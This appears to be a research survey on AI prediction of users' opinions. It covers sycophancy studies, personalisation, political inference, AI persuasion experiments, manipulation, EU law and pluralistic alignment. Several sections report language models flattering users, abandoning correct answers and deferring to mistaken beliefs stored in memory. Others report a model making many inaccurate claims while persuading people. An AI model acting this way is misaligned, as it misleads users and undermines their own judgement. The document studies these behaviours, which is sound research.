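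Researchers documented sycophancy before assistants commonly had memories. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which often abandoned correct answers when merely asked whether they were sure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

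How much people reward agreement is less clear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between answers, using an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user. In the dataset with the largest effect, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35% of cases and the one that agreed less in 25%. In the dataset with the smallest effect, the figures were 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

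The averages combine datasets with very different results. When users made an invalid moral claim, people on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Whether a reward model learns to flatter may therefore depend on whose choices it is trained on and what those people were asked to judge.

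Language models that grade answers in place of people can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with instructions for 20 values they had chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. Instructions for 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

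### Whether profiles and memories increase sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how 14 models responded to 3,298 messages from simulated users, each of which invited the model to agree with a claim. They counted a response as inappropriate agreement if it went along with a claim that needed correction or qualification. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, least for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.3 points) and most for GPT-4o Mini (21.4 points).

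The models agreed more when the profile matched the person making the claim. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were not just reacting to the presence of a profile. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Without a profile, a long conversation about science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, with and without context from their students' real conversations. The forum's members had judged the questioner to be at fault in all ten conflicts. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the questioner had done something wrong. Without context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 73% of GPT-4.1 Mini's were sycophantic. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised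 the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more sycophantic when it received the full conversations instead.

This extra flattery had little to do with accurate prediction. It was no greater when the model had a better understanding of the student's personality, and some models became more agreeable even after reading conversations that contained nothing about the student.

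The results were different for politics. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students then rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it declined to guess.

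That is the most direct evidence that predicted opinions shape an assistant's answers. The students had not told the model what they thought about most of these topics, and the question included no request for an answer that suited them. However, the effect is modest and was measured with two older models and 38 students. The ratings also don't show whether a model chose a different policy or gave a slanted description of the same one.

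Stored opinions can have much larger effects when they bear directly on the question. Bensal and colleagues wrote conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked the model a question to which that belief implied a wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one implied by the user's mistake.

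| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

With Mem0, the model's accuracy on the moral questions fell from 95% to 56%, barely above chance. The questions came from a collection of stories where most people agree on the right action, so the model was not just deferring to a reasonable difference in values.

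The full conversation led to far less sycophancy than a few sentences extracted from it. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the extraction leaves out, since the memory keeps the user's claim but can lose the assistant's objection to it. Mem0's sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's mistake, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Adding the assistant's side of the conversation to the memory, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy substantially.

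In these tests, the model had a statement from the user about the subject of the question, so the results don't show that it would guess the user's opinion on another subject and flatter the user by agreeing with it. *PersistBench* (2026) covers somewhat more indirect cases, in which the memory records a user's identity or claimed expertise as well as their beliefs. An assistant might defer to a self-described property lawyer on the effects of the apartment law, even if the lawyer's stated opinion is plainly wrong.

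### Using a prediction without flattering

Good teachers also pay attention to what their students already believe. An assistant that predicts the user will worry about local control can address that worry directly, or present the strongest case for the law in terms the user would take seriously. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that a model should recognise a user's political views but also introduce alternatives, though they did not test whether this works.

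Some evidence suggests that personal information can improve explanations. Singh and colleagues trained a model to fit its explanations to people with different educational backgrounds. An AI judge preferred its explanations to the original model's 92% of the time, compared with 81% when the original model had the same examples of each user's choices in its prompt. But the users were simulated, and they differed in education rather than opinions.

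Memories can also correct a model's mistakes. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study were right, the memory systems led models to correct 72% to 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions and 38% to 43% of those on science and medicine. These corrections are only limited reassurance, because they came from the models adopting the user's belief, which also led them to wrong answers when that belief was false.

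The differences between models are better evidence that an assistant can have information about a user without becoming much more sycophantic. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 a user profile hardly changed how often it agreed inappropriately, and giving GPT-5.1 a memory did not make it significantly more flattering. These results don't show that either model used the information well.

Researchers could test the claim about opposing arguments by giving people a case for the apartment law written either with or without knowledge of their views. They could then ask each person to state the supporters' position and have supporters judge whether the statement was fair. Asking people which version they preferred would not be enough, because they might prefer the one that challenged them less. This test would not show whether tailored arguments also change people's minds.

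Developers could also limit when a prediction influences an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving a user's profile out of the prompt when a task calls for factual correction. For the apartment law, a system could first establish the facts and main arguments without the profile, then use it to choose the tone and examples. Developers would still need to be careful about the order of the arguments, because using the profile to set it could push the opposing case so far down that few users would reach it.

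### What developers ask of their assistants

The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When OpenAI published a major revision in February 2025, it wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, include taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and not being sycophantic. The technology news site The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying that a model should be more like "a firm sounding board" than a sponge that hands out praise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

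Users and developers can override most of these guidelines. If a user asks for the best case against the apartment law, the assistant can give it without spending equal space on the case for the law. But it should not treat a prediction that the user would enjoy a one-sided answer as a request for one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. It gives Claude models considerations to weigh in each situation, though it also names some things they should never do. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. The constitution's principles can therefore influence the same kind of comparison that reward models learn from.

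Anthropic wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, lean toward balanced information and remain factually accurate on any topic. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, a principle it traces to the constitution. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's standing instructions also include passing an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own. An assistant would need a similar skill to give the apartment user a fair account of the other side.

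Both companies' rules would allow an assistant to adapt its explanation to the user, but not to change the facts or push the user toward a conclusion. Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

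In November 2025, Anthropic's own evaluation of political even-handedness scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. A model could do well on a general test like this and still slant its answers when its prompt includes a profile of the user. To detect that, an evaluator would have to ask the same model the same question about the apartment law with memories of a conservative user in its prompt, with memories of a progressive user and with none, and check whether the stated effect on rents stays the same.

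## Using predicted opinions to profile and persuade

An advertiser, a political campaign or a government could use predicted opinions for its own ends instead of the user's. Zhang and colleagues warn that organisations might tailor content or advertisements to exploit them. Suppose a builders' association runs a chatbot to win support for the apartment law. For opinion prediction to help, the chatbot would have to infer the user's views from what they write, fit a message to those views, and persuade the user more than a generic message would. Researchers have mostly tested these three steps separately, and the evidence is much stronger for the first than for the last.

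### Inferring political views from ordinary text

In an example from Staab, Vero and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2023), someone complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers had GPT-4 guess eight attributes, including location, age and income, from the comments of 520 real Reddit users. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour. When a commercial tool removed explicit mentions of places, accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for supposedly anonymous text.

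This test covered eight attributes, none of them political. The correct answers came from people who had read the same users' comments, and the researchers counted only the answers those readers were fairly sure of. The score therefore measures how well GPT-4 can replace a human investigator, and it would be lower for attributes that the comments don't reveal.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a language model could infer people's politics. They used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had named their party and 1,992 Reddit users whose comments were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. GPT-4o guessed each person's party from individual texts and rated its confidence in each guess. The researchers then used only the most confident guesses to classify each person. The table gives macro F1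 scores, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Texts used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on a non-political subject | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All of a person's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| All of a person's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Most remarks reveal little, but a profiler with a long record of someone's posts needs only a few revealing ones. Posts about religion were nearly as revealing as posts about politics, while posts about sports, fashion and films revealed less. The model's predictions were more confident when posts about cars included words such as "Tesla" or posts about music included words such as "Taylor Swift".

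These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on the public. The test included only people with a clear party, not independents. Some "non-political" texts also discussed abortion or the minimum wage, because Debate.org files those debates under health and economics. However, accuracy stayed high after the researchers applied a stricter filter.

People may reveal less to a chatbot than in a debate. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Only about one message in 200 contained the user's political views. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to infer the voting preferences of 212 Indian users in the 2024 general election. Its F1 score was 0.52 from their chats, compared with 0.46 from their Google searches and 0.29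 from the YouTube videos they had watched. India has more than two major parties, so these scores are not comparable with the American ones. The researchers had removed messages that stated facts such as age, gender or religion, but their filter did not target political statements, so some users may have told ChatGPT their political views directly.

The builders' association wants to know what the user thinks about housing, so it would also have to predict that opinion from the party label. The models that Malone and colleagues tested were often wrong, even when given both beliefs and demographics.

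### Fitting the message to the person

Some assistants already tailor their answers to a user's predicted opinions without being told to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT information about invented users that implied but never stated their politics. ChatGPT's answers leaned toward the implied views.

Developers can limit how far an assistant goes along with a user's views. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems and randomly assigned the user's political identity. Every system went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all six were capable of doing so. On abortion, however, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's position, while Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and answered almost nobody else, and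 Grok accommodated only conservatives. The systems also inferred a user's overall ideology, so their accommodation could spread to topics the user had not yet raised.

Agreeing with a user is easier than changing their mind. A campaign wants to start from what the user believes and lead them to a different view, rather than mirror their opinions.

### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute online debate. They assigned the topic and sides at random. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement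 with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

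An 81.2% increase from even odds gives a probability of about 64%, which is how often the personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human when the two were not equally persuasive.

But that result combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of using GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected estimate is that the personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). By the same arithmetic, the personalised version would be more persuasive in about 60% of unequal contests, but the data are compatible with anything from 49% to 69%. The experiment therefore does not establish that the personal data helped.

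### Personal data against training and information

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a real but small benefit. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

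The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They fine-tuned others on such data along with nine demographic and political facts. In the third method, a reward model used all this information to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other ways of making a model more persuasive.

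| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| A reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |

No form of personalisation added more than one point. By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

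The number of checkable claims a model made mattered most to its persuasiveness. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this "information density" explains 44% of the differences between their experimental conditions. But accuracy fell when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

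### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The corrected result from Salvi's team no longer contradicts the larger study. Their experiment had only 150 debates in each main condition, so it could not distinguish a large benefit from a negligible one. The larger study could detect an effect of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The two findings also sound further apart than they are because Salvi's team reports a relative change in odds, while the larger study reports a change in points.

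There may still be a real difference, because GPT-4 could learn less about participants from the debates. They argued whichever side they were assigned, so their words revealed little about what they believed, and the six facts were nearly all that GPT-4 knew about them. In the British experiments, people discussed their own opinions over several turns, so even a model with no profile could learn what a person cared about and respond to it. A profile would then add little.

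The length of the replies could matter too. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A debater who can make only one point has to choose it well, while a model that can make 25 will probably include something relevant to almost anyone. Neither team tested these explanations, but an experiment could do so by varying both the length of the replies and the amount of personal data.

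Neither study used predicted opinions. One gave the model facts people had reported about themselves, and the other gave it their stated view on the issue under discussion. Predicted opinions on topics a person had never mentioned would contain errors, so they would probably help less.

### Experiments published in 2026

Newer experiments confirm that AI can persuade people, but leave it unclear whether personal data makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with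 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In another test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

The researchers had instructed the models to provide information, the strategy that worked best in 2025. When they limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent at human speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The advantage was similar across most kinds of people, and significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. Persuaders have less need to profile people if their standard method works on nearly everyone.

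*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots arguing for immigration were more persuasive than short videos of a human advocate. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer objections, so the comparison is partly between conversation and one-way communication.

Personalising short messages had a measurable effect in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026). Participants saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with the opposite traits. Mismatched posts did worse in the first experiment, and matched posts did better in the second. The posts were limited to 280 characters, so the effect is consistent with the idea that tailoring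 matters more when there is little room for information. Only ten cents were at stake, so the results are weak evidence about larger decisions.

People's judgement of a message is a poor substitute for such tests. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they donated.

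### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement, while persuasion by reasons offers relevant considerations and leaves them able to weigh those considerations. Both can change someone's mind, so you can't distinguish them by the size of the effect. A useful test is whether the message would be as effective if the person knew why the speaker had chosen it.

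Suppose the association's chatbot predicts that the user cares about property rights and truthfully points out that the law would let owners build more on their own land. The chatbot has persuaded the user with a reason, and the argument would be just as good if the chatbot added that it had mentioned this because it guessed the user would care. The user might dislike having been profiled, but that is a complaint about privacy.

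Now suppose the chatbot also predicts that the user values local control, so it doesn't mention that the law would take decisions away from the city council. Every sentence in the message is still true, but the user would trust it less if they knew the chatbot had hidden the consideration most likely to change their mind. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on what the chatbot claims to be. People expect a debater to present one side, so they can look for the other. If the chatbot presents itself as a neutral guide, the user has no reason to look, and the omission exploits their trust.

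In the third case, the chatbot infers from the user's messages that they are afraid of losing their home. It tells them that families like theirs will be forced out unless the law passes, though it has no evidence that this is likely. This is manipulative because it works by making the user too anxious to ask how likely the danger is. Appealing to fear can be legitimate when evidence supports the fear. If the user's home really were at risk, saying so would give them a reason to act. The case also shows a weakness in the disclosure test, since a frightened person may stay frightened after learning why the chatbot said it.

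A persuader can also get around someone's judgement without knowing anything about them. Hackenburg's team estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings in the 2025 study would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and that nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate. Each claim looks like a reason, but few people could check that many in nine minutes.

### When the prediction is wrong

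A wrong prediction offers some protection against tailored persuasion. A user who cares only about rents may ignore an argument about property rights, and the donation experiment suggests that a badly matched message can do worse than a generic one. However, the false profiles in that experiment were wrong about every trait, and a real profile is usually right about some.

Wrong guesses also give people little protection from persuasion. In the British experiments, conversations without personal data moved people by 8.5 points, and personalisation added 0.43 points. If a wrong guess cancelled the benefit of personalisation, about 95% of the effect would remain.

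Wrong labels can also cause harm. Zaman and Garimella found that their model misclassified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, mostly the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify anyone over 45. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as the assumption that people with technical skills are male or Western. The researchers point out that advertisers could use such inferences to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. Someone with the wrong label could miss an offer without knowing it existed.

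A government that punishes dissent could also use predicted political views to punish people for opinions they don't hold, and they would have trouble disproving an opinion they had never expressed. People with unusual combinations of opinions are the most exposed to these errors. For people who fit the stereotype, an accurate prediction takes away their privacy.

### European law

The European rules below are those in force in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed amending two of them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers may have adopted changes since then, so it is worth checking the current rules before relying on this description.

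Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or certain other sensitive facts, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having manifestly made the data public. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 also applies to data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the authorities to publish certain officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, which could reveal an official's sexual orientation. Article 9 also covers political opinions, so the Court's reasoning extends to a system that deduces them from chats about other things.

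The prohibition also covers incorrect inferences, as the Court said in a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21). These rulings give political opinions more protection than Zaman and Garimella suggest when they write that laws like the GDPR offer virtually no protection against inferred data (citing the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt). But the prohibition is hard to enforce, because a user who never learns of an inference can't complain about it. It is also unclear how far Article 9 reaches. It clearly covers a stored label such as "conservative", but almost any long conversation could reveal someone's politics to a capable model, even if the model never writes a label down.

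The Commission's proposal would have added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The exception would not have covered building political profiles on purpose.

The regulation on political advertising (2024/900), which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter about targeting. An advertiser may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person and obtained their explicit, separate consent. Even then, it may not use profiling based on the sensitive data listed in Article 9. The regulation covers messages designed to influence legislation at any level, including local. If the apartment law were before a European city council, a builders' association could not lawfully pay to target advertisements supporting it at people it had profiled as conservatives. An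 assistant's ordinary answer to a question about the law would probably not count as advertising, since nobody has paid for it or made it part of a campaign.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Commission's 2025 proposal left both bans unchanged.

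The true argument about property rights would be lawful under Article 5. The selective argument might count as deceptive, but it would be hard to show that it caused significant harm. The message about losing a home comes closest to being banned, especially if the chatbot chose it because the user was poor. But if it only led one person to support a housing law, a regulator might still struggle to prove significant harm.

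## What opinion prediction does to the diversity of views and to political representation

An assistant that talks to millions of people can change which opinions get heard, even if it never manipulates anyone. Opinion prediction could support pluralism, the aim that AI systems serve people with differing values without favouring or ignoring some of them, because a model that can predict only the average view has little to offer a minority that rejects that view. But predictions are least reliable for people with unusual combinations of views, and errors matter more when a prediction is counted as a person's vote.

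### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that ordinary training on human feedback fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They used questions from international surveys to compare several older models before and after assistant training. With this training, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and the American public's rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama-2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

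They distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose 55% of a city's residents support the apartment law, 35% oppose it and 10% are unsure.

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so it explains why some residents support the law and others oppose it. An answer is reasonable if some evidence favours it or a substantial part of the population agrees with it.
- A steerable model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of a tenant or a libertarian.
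- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people asked for its opinion, it would support the law about 55 times.

Steerable pluralism depends most on extrapolation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of it, with the user's values as the chosen perspective. For the apartment law, the assistant would have to infer those values from the user's remarks on other subjects. A distributional model needs the percentage of a population that holds each view, which a survey can supply if pollsters have asked the question. An Overton model needs information about which views exist in society, but not about which of them the user holds.

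An Overton model can create a false balance by giving a poorly supported view as much space as a well-supported one. A steerable model can stereotype people if the perspectives it is steered toward are too broad. A distributional model requires someone to choose which population it should match, and it is poorly suited to giving advice because a person who asks once gets a randomly chosen opinion.

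A developer can therefore protect minority views to some extent without profiling anyone. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several reasonable views. An earlier system did this by combining a main model with models of different communities. But an answer of readable length can't include every view. Someone who opposes the law for an uncommon reason may find only the common reasons in the answer, and an assistant that correctly predicted their view could serve that person better.

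### Personalisation and its bounds

A model without personalisation still favours some people's preferences. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out that five contractors supplied half of the feedback data in one project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% in another. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Personalisation could give other people more useful answers and a say in how their assistant behaves.

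The same paper lists risks to individuals, including reinforced biases and "essentialism", treating a person as if a label defined them. Across society, these risks could together lead to polarisation. Kirk and colleagues reasoned largely from experience with social media, recommendation systems and earlier AI systems, because public chatbots did not yet offer this kind of personalisation.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) develops an earlier proposal by the same researchers to limit personalisation in three tiers. Governments or international bodies set restrictions that nobody can override, the company adds its own restrictions or requirements, and users personalise the model within those limits. For example, a company might require its assistant to tell everyone the same thing about how a policy affects rents, while letting a user ask for a religious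 perspective on housing.

Predicted opinions don't fit easily into this scheme, because Kirk and colleagues define personalisation as learning from a user's feedback on the model's answers. Users gain some control over the assistant when they ask for a conservative perspective, but not when it classes them as conservative without telling them. In that case, they may never find out that the third tier contains a choice they didn't make.

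### Echo chambers and convergence

Critics of personalisation worry that users will hear their predicted views repeated and drift into separate camps, while critics of relying on a few large models worry that everyone will come to think alike. Both could happen at once. Suppose that 60 of 100 conservatives and 40 of 100 progressives oppose the apartment law, and that each person hears their own group's majority view until they adopt it. All 100 conservatives would then oppose the law and all 100 progressives would support it. The overall split would still be even, so a poll that reported only the total would not show the loss of disagreement within each group.

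Some evidence of convergence comes from AI systems that write on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later write opinions on new topics while the user is away. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview opened with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of the agents had substantial notes about their users.

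Opinions remained similar even with more varied agents or longer notes. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions with an average similarity of 0.747. Agents with longer notes produced opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15 between note length and similarity).

The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and the people who were interviewed may differ from those who weren't. Text similarity is also an imperfect measure, since two opinions can begin with the same words and reach different conclusions. Still, these texts represented the users' opinions in the debates, so the debates could lose variety even if the users disagreed as much as before.

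Experiments on people's own opinions have had mixed results. In a randomised trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) gave some people an assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Participants' policy positions did not change.

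*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found that people's positions converged after they used the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a small group might all endorse. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80–20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups used the system. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

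The convergence may have little to do with AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar effect when a human mediator wrote the group's preferred statement. Moving toward a compromise after reading it is also different from repeatedly hearing one's own predicted opinion.

The same study included an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All of its groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit did not move.

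Either a political slant in the shared model or good arguments could produce this pattern, so Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when more of the AI's statements leaned toward one side. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15), but the estimate was slightly positive, so the test doesn't rule out a small influence.

None of these experiments tested what happens when an assistant repeats a user's predicted views for months. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants that do or don't use such predictions, then comparing how much opinions vary within political groups and across the whole sample.

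### How the Habermas Machine predicts a ranking

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds a simulated election each time it chooses a statement. The process has five steps:

1. Each member of the group, usually one of five, privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
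3. A personalised reward model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns these scores into one predicted ranking per person.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings. It compares the drafts in pairs and, if no draft beats all the others, follows the strongest chains of victories.
5. The group receives the best drafts, ranks them and criticises the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to write and select new drafts.

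A single prediction error can change a close result. Suppose three of five people would rank draft X above draft Y. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preference of one of the three, Y wins by three votes to two. But people rank the selected drafts themselves, so the predictions determine which drafts they see, not which one they accept.

In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Members who held the minority view made up 29% of each group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the system's first statements, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

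A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's endorsement of the statements. The predictions therefore need to be about equally accurate for everyone. A reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They would still have one vote each in the simulated election, but it might go to a draft they dislike. The researchers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and asking for more information when a prediction is uncertain.

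The system worked on topics absent from its training data, but its predictions are still interpolation because each participant had just written a paragraph about the topic.

Other critics question whether deliberation should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not argue that it should. The paper also describes a recurring criticism that people's endorsement is not enough, because they should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

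A statement that everyone can accept may give policymakers little to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two AI models judge the results. The website's method, in which agents write and rank the statements, produced the most representative ones. The judges rated these statements 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single prompt that asked for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well these specific statements represented the agents, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

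### Generative social choice

A group that can't agree on one statement could instead publish several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing a short list of statements that represents a population in proportion to its opinions. The method uses a language model for discriminative queries, which predict how highly a person would rate a statement, and generative queries, which are meant to find the statement that a group of a given size would rate most highly.

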